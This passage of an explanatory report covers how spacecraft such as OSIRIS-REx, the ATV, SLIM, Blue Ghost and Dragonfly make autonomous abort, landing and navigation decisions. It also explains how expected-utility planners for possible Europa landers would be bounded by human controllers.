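Ignoring the risk of the retreat, the rule above gives a 0.5% limit for a mission that considers losing the spacecraft 200 times as bad as aborting an attempt. This seems reasonable for OSIRIS-REx, which could make up to three attempts.

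The limit also affected the choice of site. The team estimated a chance of slightly under 8% that the probe would abort at the preferred site, Nightingale. The chance was about a tenth of that at the other finalist, Osprey, but Nightingale had more fine material. If the chances were 8% and 0.8%, the probe had a 92% chance of reaching the surface at Nightingale and a 99.2% chance at Osprey. Nightingale then offered the better chance of an adequate sample on the first attempt as long as a touch there was at least 8% more likely to collect one than a touch at Osprey (99.2 ÷ 92 = 1.08).

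The mission's planning board split over this. A minority preferred Osprey because it expected any touch to collect enough, whatever the models predicted about gravel, but the majority preferred Nightingale. Burns and Lauretta give reasons why a poor sample would have been worse than an abort. The team would have had trouble recognising a poor sample, and the first touch would probably have disturbed the landmarks that the software needed, so any second attempt would have had to be at the backup site. The project's two leaders chose Nightingale, and NASA's associate administrator for science agreed.

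People therefore approved the site, the landmarks, the map and the 0.5% limit. They also observed the software in two rehearsals before it had to make any decisions. In the first, in April 2020, it converged on a predicted contact point 2.6 metres from the target. The second, in August, continued through the burn that matched Bennu's rotation. Independent navigation experts had reviewed the software before the first rehearsal.

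In flight, the predicted point was safe, so the probe continued. *Contact with Bennu! Flight Performance Versus Prediction of OSIRIS-REx TAG Sample Collection* (2022) reports that it came within 1 metre of the target. The flight therefore tested the prediction and the decision to continue, but not the retreat from 5 metres.

Bennu's surface was still softer than the team expected. The sampling head sank almost half a metre into it and threw up a shower of debris. The hazard map covered visible boulders, and no threshold on it could have detected ground this soft. The probe escaped because it was going to back away after contact in any case.

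Controllers on the ground would decide whether to try again. The mission needed 60 grams. Controllers would estimate the sample's mass by spinning the probe with its arm extended, a method with a standard error of 15 grams. The team had planned to lean towards storing the sample if it was more than 90% confident that the sample was large enough. A reading of 80 grams would meet that threshold, because it is 1.33 standard errors above the requirement, which gives about 91% confidence.

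The team never made the measurement. Pictures showed that a rock had wedged open the flap of the sampling head and that material escaped whenever the arm moved. Spinning the probe would have lost more, so the team stored the sample at once, with the associate administrator's agreement. This ruled out a second attempt. The capsule delivered 121.6 grams to Earth in 2023.

### Tianwen-2's first sample

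China's Tianwen-2 collected material on its first sampling attempt, on 5 December 2026. Its target, 2016HO3, is a small asteroid that accompanies Earth around the Sun. The China National Space Administration's announcement, *天问二号探测器首次成功开展小行星采样*, describes the asteroid as the smallest body any mission has sampled, with a complex rotation.

At a height of 30 metres, the probe used its own navigation and control to match the asteroid's rotation and line itself up with the sampling area. It then descended vertically, collected its sample and rose again. *China's Tianwen-2 probe conducts first asteroid sampling* (李, 2026), a Xinhua report, puts the contact at 11:59 a.m. Beijing time and describes a sampling device that uses brushes and fast-moving gas. CNSA puts the operation at 30 metres at 7:30 a.m. If both times are right, the probe may have spent more than four hours on the last part of its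 approach.

Before this, the team had been studying the asteroid since July, had simulated the sampling on the ground, and had sent the probe down to several heights to test its control and the sampling strategy. CNSA describes the approach as exploring, designing and deciding while the mission flew. People on the ground chose the sampling area and will decide on further attempts. CNSA plans to make these before the probe leaves in April 2027, if the spacecraft is safe.

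The announcement does not give the trigger for an abort or the lowest height at which the probe could have turned back. The success shows that Tianwen-2 could carry out the last 30 metres by itself, but not how it would have handled an obstacle.

### A separate pilot for Europe's cargo ship

The risks are different when a spacecraft approaches people. ESA's Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), which carried supplies to the International Space Station, flew its approach automatically. It weighed 20.7 tonnes, and a collision could have severely damaged the station.

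ESA's *New state of the art software will safeguard ATV rendezvous* (2006) describes three identical main computers that flew the ATV and checked one another, and a separate computer called the Monitoring and Safing Unit. This unit constantly compared the ATV's position and the main computers' performance with stored values. If the main computers failed during the approach, or the ATV's movements endangered the station, the unit disconnected the main computers and ordered a collision avoidance manoeuvre. It then turned the ATV towards the Sun to keep its solar panels lit.

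The unit had its own software, batteries, thrusters and sensors for tracking the ATV's path, and shared only propellant with the main system. It was much more independent than DART's collision avoidance.

ESA also kept the unit simple. It responded to every danger in the same way, by moving the vehicle away, so it needed only 15,000 lines of code, compared with about a million on the whole vehicle. The code repeated a fixed cycle every tenth of a second. This simplicity let engineers test the unit far more thoroughly than the main software. A separate contractor, the Danish firm Rovsing, repeated much of the checking and ran stress tests designed solely to break the code.

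The team tested this avoidance manoeuvre in orbit before the first ATV, Jules Verne, went near the station. *European space freighter checks avoidance feature* (Clark, 2008) reports that on 14 March 2008, when the ATV was more than 16,000 km behind the station, controllers in Toulouse ordered it to back away from an imaginary point. The main control system shut down, the monitoring unit took over, and the manoeuvre worked. In a real emergency, four thrusters would push the ATV away at about 5 metres per second.

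An unnecessary retreat would have been inconvenient but tolerable. ESA's *Jules Verne ready to demonstrate critical manoeuvre* notes that the manoeuvre leaves the ATV in survival mode after a complete computer reset, and that exiting this mode takes a couple of hours. The team had another opportunity to dock 48 hours later. These consequences are minor compared with a collision with an inhabited station, so they justify a very low threshold for retreating.

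### Who could stop the ATV

The monitoring unit was one of several ways to halt an approach. ESA's *Astronaut's role in mission control* lists four commands available to the crew: HOLD, RETREAT, ESCAPE and ABORT. ESCAPE and ABORT both sent the ATV away, but ABORT used separate hardware and software in case the main computers failed completely.

| Who | What they could order | What they went by |
|---|---|---|
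| Monitoring and Safing Unit | Collision avoidance manoeuvre | Its own sensors and stored limits |
| Station crew | Hold, retreat, escape or abort | Video and a few essential readings |
| Controllers in Toulouse | Hold, retreat, resume or collision avoidance | Full telemetry from the ATV |

Who should respond to a fault depended on how far away the ATV was. If a fault appeared when it was more than 20 metres away, the crew's main task was to report it, because controllers had more information and there was still time to use it. Within 20 metres, the crew could send the ATV away themselves if it left its approach corridor or if its safety system had a problem. The flight director in Toulouse could interrupt the approach even if the astronauts saw nothing wrong.

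Controllers commanded the last few metres of the approach only after the crew had authorised this final stretch. Any one of the parties could stop the approach on its own. This arrangement produces more false aborts than a single decision-maker would, since each party adds its own mistakes, but it makes a collision less likely because all of them have to miss the danger.

Most of these decisions were written down before launch. ESA's *Flight rules* explains that the rules specified what the flight director should decide in each situation, based on long studies of combinations of failures. The Toulouse control centre wrote the rules for the ATV's free flight by itself. The control centres in Toulouse, Houston and Moscow shared the rules for the approach and docking so that they would not have to negotiate while the ATV was closing in.

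A few days before Jules Verne docked on 3 April 2008, the crew also held a rehearsal in which they ordered it back from 11 metres to 19 metres and then commanded it to escape. It carried out both commands.

### Choosing a site when retreat is impossible

A crewed lunar lander can carry an ascent engine that takes it back to orbit. Most robotic landers have no such engine and too little fuel to climb away, so r in the abort rule is almost 1. If a retreat from low altitude would destroy the lander 95% of the time, aborting makes sense only when continuing is more than 95% likely to fail.

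The lander can still compare places to land. Each reachable site has a risk from its terrain and a further risk from the diversion, which uses fuel and leaves less time to slow down. In a hypothetical case, the ground straight ahead carries a 3% risk. A site 200 metres away has a 1% terrain risk and adds 0.5% for the diversion, while one 500 metres away has a 0.2% terrain risk but adds 2%. The lander should choose the site 200 metres away, which has the lowest total risk at 1.5%, even though the farthest site has the safest ground.

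Perseverance picked its own landing spot in Jezero Crater in February 2021. Scientists and engineers had selected the crater years earlier and used pictures from orbit to prepare two maps for the descent. One showed landmarks the spacecraft could use to find its position, and the other rated the ground for hazards such as cliffs, boulders and sand.

People had judged every possible landing place in advance, and the software only decided which judgement applied. This made its choices easy to check, but it could not react to anything missing from the map. Perseverance had no sensor to search the ground for new hazards, so it would have missed a boulder too small to see from orbit.

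### SLIM's missing nozzle

Japan's space agency, JAXA, built the SLIM lander to land within 100 metres of a chosen point on the Moon. During its descent on 20 January 2024, Japanese time, SLIM compared pictures of craters with a stored map and steered to within about 10 metres of its intended course. At a height of about 50 metres, it lost most of the thrust from one of its two main engines. A picture from its navigation camera appeared to show an engine nozzle lying on the surface.

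At that height SLIM could not abort the landing, and nobody on Earth could help. Its software detected that something was wrong, continued the descent on the remaining engine, and limited the sideways drift as much as it could. SLIM touched down about 55 metres from its target, within the required 100 metres. Its vertical speed was lower than the designers had allowed for, but its sideways speed and orientation were outside their limits, and it came to rest on its nose with its solar panels facing the wrong way.

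JAXA had approved SLIM's target, crater map and control software, but the software had to work out the path to the actual landing point as the thrust changed. It needed to detect that the lander was not moving as commanded and keep using whatever control remained, which was simpler than diagnosing the broken nozzle. Some days later, when sunlight reached the panels, SLIM powered up again and took more pictures.

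The landing also shows why a threshold alone can be a poor basis for deciding whether to abort near the ground. Many fault rules would call for stopping after the loss of a main engine. Shutting down would have dropped SLIM from 50 metres, so continuing the descent despite the damage was the safest option left.

### Blue Ghost's search for clear ground

Blue Ghost, a lander from the American company Firefly Aerospace, landed upright in Mare Crisium, a lava plain on the Moon, on 2 March 2025. Like Perseverance and SLIM, it used terrain-relative navigation to find its position. Late in the descent, it also scanned the ground for slopes, craters and rocks, including any that were not on maps, and moved its landing point to avoid them. Firefly reported that it touched down within 100 metres of its target.

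Firefly and NASA had agreed on the landing area, and engineers had defined what counted as a hazard and how far the lander could divert to avoid one. Within those limits, Blue Ghost chose a spot that nobody had inspected. This is broader authority than Perseverance had, and it depends more on the sensors. Engineers can find a map error during months of review on the ground, but if the software mistakes a shadow for a crater or misses a rock, the error affects the landing within seconds.

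A map made beforehand and a search for hazards during the descent work best together. The map lets the lander avoid large hazards while it still has enough height and fuel to move hundreds of metres. The search can find smaller hazards, but only once the lander is close enough to see them, and by then it can move much less. If the site chosen from the map is a field of boulders, even a perfect sensor may find no safe ground within reach.

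## Decisions planned for Dragonfly and ocean-world landers

Perseverance and Blue Ghost landed in areas already mapped from orbit. NASA's Dragonfly, a rotorcraft about the size of a car, will fly over the dunes of Saturn's moon Titan without a map detailed enough to show boulders. Titan is one of the ocean worlds, bodies thought to have liquid water under their ice. Engineers have also proposed landers for two others, Jupiter's moon Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus, but only Dragonfly is a funded mission.

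Lorenz's *The Dragonfly New Frontiers Mission to Titan* (2024) reports that NASA confirmed Dragonfly's development in April 2024. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) manages the mission and is assembling the craft in Maryland. NASA (2026) announced on 23 October that Dragonfly had completed its first simulated flight, and Aerospace America's *NASA’s Dragonfly moving through integration and testing at APL* (2026) described the work six days later. By mid-November, technicians had fitted all seven science cameras. Jspace News' *Dragonfly's seven science cameras installed for Titan* (2026) gives a launch date of July 2028 and an arrival date of 2034.

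*EDL Concept of Operations for the Dragonfly Rotorcraft Mission to Titan* (Wright, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent description of the arrival and first flight. It was written about a year after the mission passed its critical design review. The main account of later flights is a preliminary navigation design from 2023, so some of its details may have changed.

### Half an hour in the air, weeks on the ground

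A typical Dragonfly flight will last about 30 minutes, but a signal from Saturn takes more than an hour to reach Earth, so the craft will have landed before controllers learn that it has taken off. It therefore has to make every in-flight decision itself.

On the ground, Dragonfly has far more time. A day on Titan lasts 384 hours, or 16 Earth days. In *Dragonfly*, an early description of the concept, Lorenz, Turtle and colleagues (2018) explain that Earth always appears within 6 degrees of the Sun in Titan's sky. The lander can therefore contact Earth only in the daytime, which lasts about eight Earth days. That allows more than 60 message exchanges if antennas on Earth are available.

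At night, Dragonfly hibernates and recharges its battery from a plutonium generator. In the 2018 paper, the generator's expected output on Titan is about 70 watts, much too little for flying, so the craft can fly only on stored energy. Wright and colleagues plan one flight every one or two Titan days, and Dragonfly will spend roughly a thousandth of its time in the air.

Dragonfly loses little by waiting for people to decide what it should do next, because its generator keeps working. Signal delay means people cannot control it in flight, but the long gap between flights gives them time to make most of the other decisions.

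### Landing where nobody has looked

Dragonfly's first flight will give the software its widest authority, because the craft cannot survey a landing site before it arrives. The descent through Titan's thick atmosphere takes more than two hours, mostly under parachutes, and its length is uncertain by nearly 1,000 seconds. The software must carry out about 350 events in that time. Beforehand, the software disables hibernation and the safe-mode response, much as Cassini's engineers disabled fault monitors for the burn at Saturn. Until Dragonfly lands, it can send Earth only simple tones to report its progress.

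About 900 metres above the ground, the craft drops out of its protective shell and falls briefly before its rotors take control. It then looks for a place to land:

1. It flies north, descending to about 110 metres. This course crosses the dunes at right angles, which should shorten the search.
2. It scans the ground with a lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and builds a relief map. The software marks rocks more than 25 centimetres high and slopes steeper than 10 degrees.
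3. It looks for areas at least 10 metres in radius with few or no hazards, and ranks them by the estimated chance of a safe touchdown.
4. Once it has a site that also appears in its navigation pictures, it turns round and flies back.
5. It matches new pictures with those it took on the way out, corrects its position estimate, and begins to descend over the site.

Dragonfly uses its lidar to judge whether the ground is safe and its camera to find the same ground again. Without the return pass, an error in the position estimate could cause it to land next to the safe area.

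Battery charge limits how long the craft can search for a safe landing site. Wright and colleagues expect the first flight to last 20 to 40 minutes, depending partly on the battery and on how soon the craft finds a safe site. It must land with more than half its charge left so it can start work on the surface.

At 20 metres, the software stops using the camera and lidar because the rotors may stir up dust. The lander slows to 0.4 metres per second, so the rest of the descent takes about 50 seconds. At 5 metres, the lander is committed to landing. The software also stops using the pressure sensors, which the airflow near the ground may disturb, and relies only on gyroscopes and accelerometers.

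Touchdown detection also starts only at 5 metres. A false touchdown signal probably made Mars Polar Lander shut down its engines at 40 metres. If Dragonfly made the same mistake at 5 metres and its rotors gave no more lift, it would hit the ground at about 3.7 metres per second, ignoring air resistance, which is the speed reached in a 70-centimetre drop on Earth. But this protection depends on the height estimate. If the software calculated 5 metres when the craft was really at 50, touchdown detection would start too early.

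After landing, Dragonfly will shut down its flight equipment, turn an antenna to search for Earth, photograph its surroundings, and measure the weather. Controllers will use this information to decide whether to proceed with each step of preparing the craft for surface work.

### Surveying one site and landing at another

Later flights can avoid landing on ground that nobody has examined. Schilling, McGee and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Design of the Dragonfly Navigation Filter*, describe two patterns. On a scout flight, Dragonfly surveys a new site and returns to where it took off. On a leapfrog flight, it surveys a new site but lands at one it surveyed earlier. A series of flights might look like this:

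| Flight | Takes off from | Surveys | Lands at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (scout) | A | B | A |
| 2 (leapfrog) | A | C | B |
| 3 (leapfrog) | B | D | C |

Dragonfly always lands at a site it has already surveyed, and after the first flight it moves forward every time. People also have at least 16 days between flights to study the survey of B and reject the site before Dragonfly goes there. The drawback is that on the second flight, the craft has to fly past B to C and then back to B, which uses energy that could have taken it further.

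The ground's direct control of Dragonfly ends with the flight command, which software called the Flight Mode Manager carries out. The craft has to warm its motors before take-off. They freeze between flights because keeping them warm would take more power than the craft has, according to Planetary Radio's *Flying on Titan* (2026), an interview with two team members.

Dragonfly also has to find out which way it is facing. Titan has no useful magnetic field, and haze hides the stars, so the craft uses its gyroscopes to sense the moon's rotation. Titan turns at only 0.94 degrees an hour, and Schilling and colleagues calculate that reaching a given accuracy takes about 16 times as long as on Earth. The wait is worthwhile because a heading error of 1 degree would put the craft 87 metres off course after 5 km.

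### Finding the way without a map

In the air, Dragonfly measures its movement by comparing pictures of the ground. The software uses the shift of a feature between two pictures, together with the craft's height, to calculate the distance travelled. Small errors add up, as they do with inertial measurements.

To limit errors in its estimated position, Dragonfly saves some pictures, which the team calls breadcrumbs, with its position estimate from when it took each one. On the way back, the craft matches its current view with these pictures and corrects the drift that has built up since it took them. It also keeps some for the next flight so it can find a site it surveyed weeks before.

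Dunes can look much alike, so a picture may seem to match in more than one position. *Preliminary Flight Testing of Dragonfly's Electro-Optical Terrain Sensing Function* (Witte, Jenkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a test for this. The software scores every possible shift between the two pictures, divides the second-best score by the best, and rejects the match as ambiguous if the result is above 0.6. For example, if the two best shifts scored 50 and 35, the ratio would be 0.7 and the software would reject the match.

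This test checks how clear the measurement is, whereas the one that made Hakuto-R's software reject a working altimeter's readings checked whether they agreed with the craft's own prediction. The software still uses the position estimate to choose which saved picture to compare. If the estimate is badly wrong, the two pictures may show different ground and no match will pass.

Breadcrumbs can also make the software underestimate the error in its position estimate. Suppose Dragonfly's estimate was 10 metres off when it saved 25 pictures, and it matches all 25 on the way back. If the software treated them as independent measurements, each with an uncertainty of 10 metres, it would calculate a combined uncertainty of 10 ÷ √25, or 2 metres. But the pictures share the same error, so the estimate would still be 10 metres off. The software might then mistake a correct measurement from another source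 for a fault.

Schilling and colleagues found that the uncertainty collapsed in this way when their filter ignored the shared error. Tracking every saved picture in full would solve the problem, but it requires too much computation for the flight processor. They instead use an approximation that keeps part of the connection between successive pictures, and report that it performs well.

In May 2022, the team tested the picture matching on a half-size rotorcraft over the Imperial Sand Dunes in California. After flights with a human pilot or a commercial autopilot, the craft made four fully autonomous flights of about ten minutes each. Its shadow caused trouble in some pictures, a problem the team does not expect under Titan's hazy sky. Unlike Dragonfly, whose lidar can measure the slope of the ground, the test craft had only a simple rangefinder, so the software had to treat the ground as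 flat and did worse over dune crests.

These flights tested the method over real sand, but at an altitude of about 100 metres, whereas Dragonfly will usually cruise at 400 metres. Witte and colleagues used the test craft to look for weaknesses in the design, not to verify that it met its requirements.

### When Dragonfly can turn back

Unlike most robotic landers, Dragonfly can climb away from a bad site and stay in the air while its battery lasts, so it has more options until the last 5 metres of descent. The Flight Mode Manager responds to problems, and leapfrog flights give Dragonfly surveyed sites where it can land.

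Suppose, using invented distances, that site B is 3 km from the take-off site A, and a new site C is 3 km beyond B. If a fault appears after 2 km, Dragonfly could go back 2 km to A or on 1 km to B, and people could have approved both sites in advance. If the fault appears after 5 km, C is only 1 km ahead and B is 2 km behind, but the craft has not surveyed C. At 10 metres per second, going back to B takes 100 seconds longer. The extra flight time is usually worth it to land on known ground, unless the battery is nearly empty.

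In a worse emergency, the craft might need to land somewhere else entirely. The software that searches for a site on the first flight could in principle do so again. This would give Dragonfly much more authority than it has on an ordinary leapfrog flight, when it only has to find a place people have had time to examine.

The craft is also designed to continue after some failures. It has eight rotors in four pairs, and the 2018 concept could tolerate the loss of at least one rotor. It carries two inertial measurement units, the same kind of instrument that gave misleading readings on Schiaparelli. In the 2023 design, the software compares the two units to identify a faulty gyroscope or accelerometer, and keeps the backup calibrated during flight so it can take over.

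Other backups are less independent. The craft has two pressure sensors for measuring its height, but both take in air through the same opening. A disturbance there could affect both sensors in the same way, and comparing their readings would not reveal it. Schilling and colleagues note that the sensors' errors could be related, and planned to examine this with wind tunnel data.

### Why a Europa lander could not wait

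A lander on Europa would have much less time to consult people. The main mission concept uses non-rechargeable batteries that would last a few weeks. Europa takes about 85 hours to orbit Jupiter and always keeps the same side towards the planet, so Earth would be below the lander's horizon for about 42 hours in each orbit. When Earth is in view, a signal takes about half an hour to an hour each way.

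Unlike Dragonfly, which gains energy while it waits, a Europa lander would lose energy. If its battery held 600 units and it used one unit an hour to stay warm and run its computer, it could survive for 25 days without doing anything else. If an attempt to collect a sample failed just after Earth set, waiting 42 hours for advice would use 42 units, or 7% of the battery. Trying again without waiting would use less energy if an attempt took 40 units.

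The lander would also face choices that people could not settle beforehand, because nobody has seen Europa's surface closely enough to know how hard the ice is or where an arm could reach it. The lander might have to choose where to dig, decide whether to repeat a failed attempt, and give up one measurement to save energy for another. Perseverance's planner, by contrast, only schedules activities that people have already chosen.

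Ground controllers could write a separate instruction for each combination of events, but three possible digging sites, up to three attempts at each and a few levels of remaining energy already produce dozens of combinations. An onboard planner can instead calculate what to do from the lander's current situation.

### Choosing by expected utility

JPL has been developing a planner for this purpose. Chien describes its method as decision-theoretic planning, in which software chooses the plan with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that represents how much people value a result. To find a plan's expected utility, the software multiplies the utility of each possible result by its probability and adds the products:

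expected utility = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + …

Suppose a lander can dig at two sites. Site A is smooth ice. An attempt there has an 80% chance of success and uses 30 units of energy, and scientists value a sample from it at 60 points. Site B is a crack where fresher material may have reached the surface. An attempt there has a 50% chance of success and uses 40 units, but a sample is worth 100 points. All the numbers in this example are invented.

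The lander can analyse one sample before it next contacts Earth. It has 80 units available after reserving enough to send the results, which are useless unless they reach Earth. The outcomes at the two sites are unrelated.

| Plan | Expected utility | Most energy it could use |
|---|---|---|
| Dig at A only | 48 | 30 |
| Dig at B only | 50 | 40 |
| Dig at A; if that fails, dig at B | 58 | 70 |
| Dig at B; if that fails, dig at A | 74 | 70 |

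The last plan is best because the lander tries for the more valuable sample first and, if that fails, still has a good chance of getting the other. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 100 for success at B, plus 0.5 × 0.8 × 60 for failure at B followed by success at A.

If the cold has drained the battery to 50 units, the lander has enough energy for only one attempt. Digging at A would leave 20 units, enough for a set of pictures that would use 15 units and add 5 points. That would bring the total to 53, compared with 50 for B, so the lander should dig at A. A plan written on Earth before the battery weakened would have sent it to B.

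The planner also has to learn from failure. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the ice at B is soft, in which case an attempt succeeds 80% of the time, and a 40% chance that it is hard, in which case only 5% succeed. Together these give the original 50%. If the first attempt fails, hard ice becomes the more likely explanation:

chance of soft ice after a failure = (0.6 × 0.2) ÷ 0.5 = 24%

A second attempt at B would now succeed only 23% of the time, so its expected utility is 23 points. Moving to A has an expected utility of 48 points and uses less energy. But if the lander's sensors show that the arm slipped before it touched the ice, the failure is not evidence about how hard the ice is, so the chance of success at B is still 50% and trying again is slightly better than moving. A lander following a fixed rule such as "try twice, then move" would respond to both failures in the same way.

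### Turning scientists' priorities into numbers

Perseverance's planner selects activities strictly in order of priority, but a planner with utilities can make trade-offs between them. For example, it can replace a long measurement that will probably fail with several short ones that will probably work.

This flexibility can lead to bad choices if people set the point values carelessly. If a sample is worth 100 points and every picture is worth 10, the planner would choose 11 pictures over a guaranteed sample, which few scientists would want. Scientists can prevent this by making each extra picture worth less. If the first is worth 10 points, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, no number of pictures can reach 20 points. Scientists would have to agree on these values before landing, when they know least about what the lander will find, but they could revise them at each contact.

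Probabilities are harder to set than values, because people can decide how much a sample is worth to them but not how hard Europa's ice is. In the example, a lander with energy for only one attempt, and no other use for that energy, should dig at B only if its chance of success there is above 48%. An estimate of 50% is barely above that, and nobody could be confident in that estimate on an unexplored moon.

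With energy for two attempts, the planner's choice depends much less on the estimated chance of success at B. The lander should start at B as long as that chance isn't zero, because it can still try A afterward.

Ground controllers could limit the planner in simpler ways, such as ruling out certain places, capping the energy the lander may use before the next contact, or requiring it to send its most important data before starting anything risky. These limits would hold even if the planner's utilities or probabilities were wrong, although a strict energy cap could also prevent a second attempt that was worth the energy.

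Controllers would find such a planner hard to judge by its results, because even the best plan in the example leaves the lander without a sample 10% of the time. To tell whether a failure came from bad luck or a bad decision, engineers would need a record of the probabilities and utilities the planner used.

### Trials on glaciers

JPL held field trials for its Europa lander work on the Matanuska Glacier in Alaska in 2022. Chien's talk mentions the trials and the planning method but does not report how often the planner succeeded or what went wrong.

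Tests on a glacier can show whether the planner copes with uneven ice, failed movements and wrong estimates, but they cannot reproduce Europa's extreme cold, weak gravity or lack of air, all of which could change how ice breaks and how an arm handles it. A high success rate in Alaska would therefore be stronger evidence of the planner's ability to recover from surprises than of its chance of collecting a sample on Europa.

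JPL also tested a snake-shaped robot named EELS (Exobiology Extant Life Surveyor) on Canada's Athabasca Glacier in 2022 and 2023. EELS could one day crawl into the vents through which Enceladus sprays water into space. It would need authority over its route as well as its work schedule, because people could not survey the inside of a vent beforehand and ice would block a direct radio link to Earth.

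A robot in a vent would also have to decide when to stop going deeper. Every metre could bring it closer to fresh material but also lengthen the trip back to where it could transmit its findings. Dragonfly can limit this kind of risk by surveying a site and landing there another day, but a robot in a vent has to enter unknown ground to survey it.

A lander that stayed on Enceladus's surface might need less authority than one on Europa. The Enceladus Orbilander, a concept from APL, would orbit the moon first so that people could study possible landing sites in its pictures. It would then work on the surface for about two years on nuclear power. Signals would take as long as they do from Titan, but with steady power the lander could usually wait for a reply. Limited battery life and loss of contact therefore create more need for wide authority than distance does.

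The Europa lander and Enceladus projects have no approved missions, and Chien's talk presents them as concepts. However, Chien lists a programme called Europa Lander Feed-Forward among the funders of the planner flown on Perseverance.
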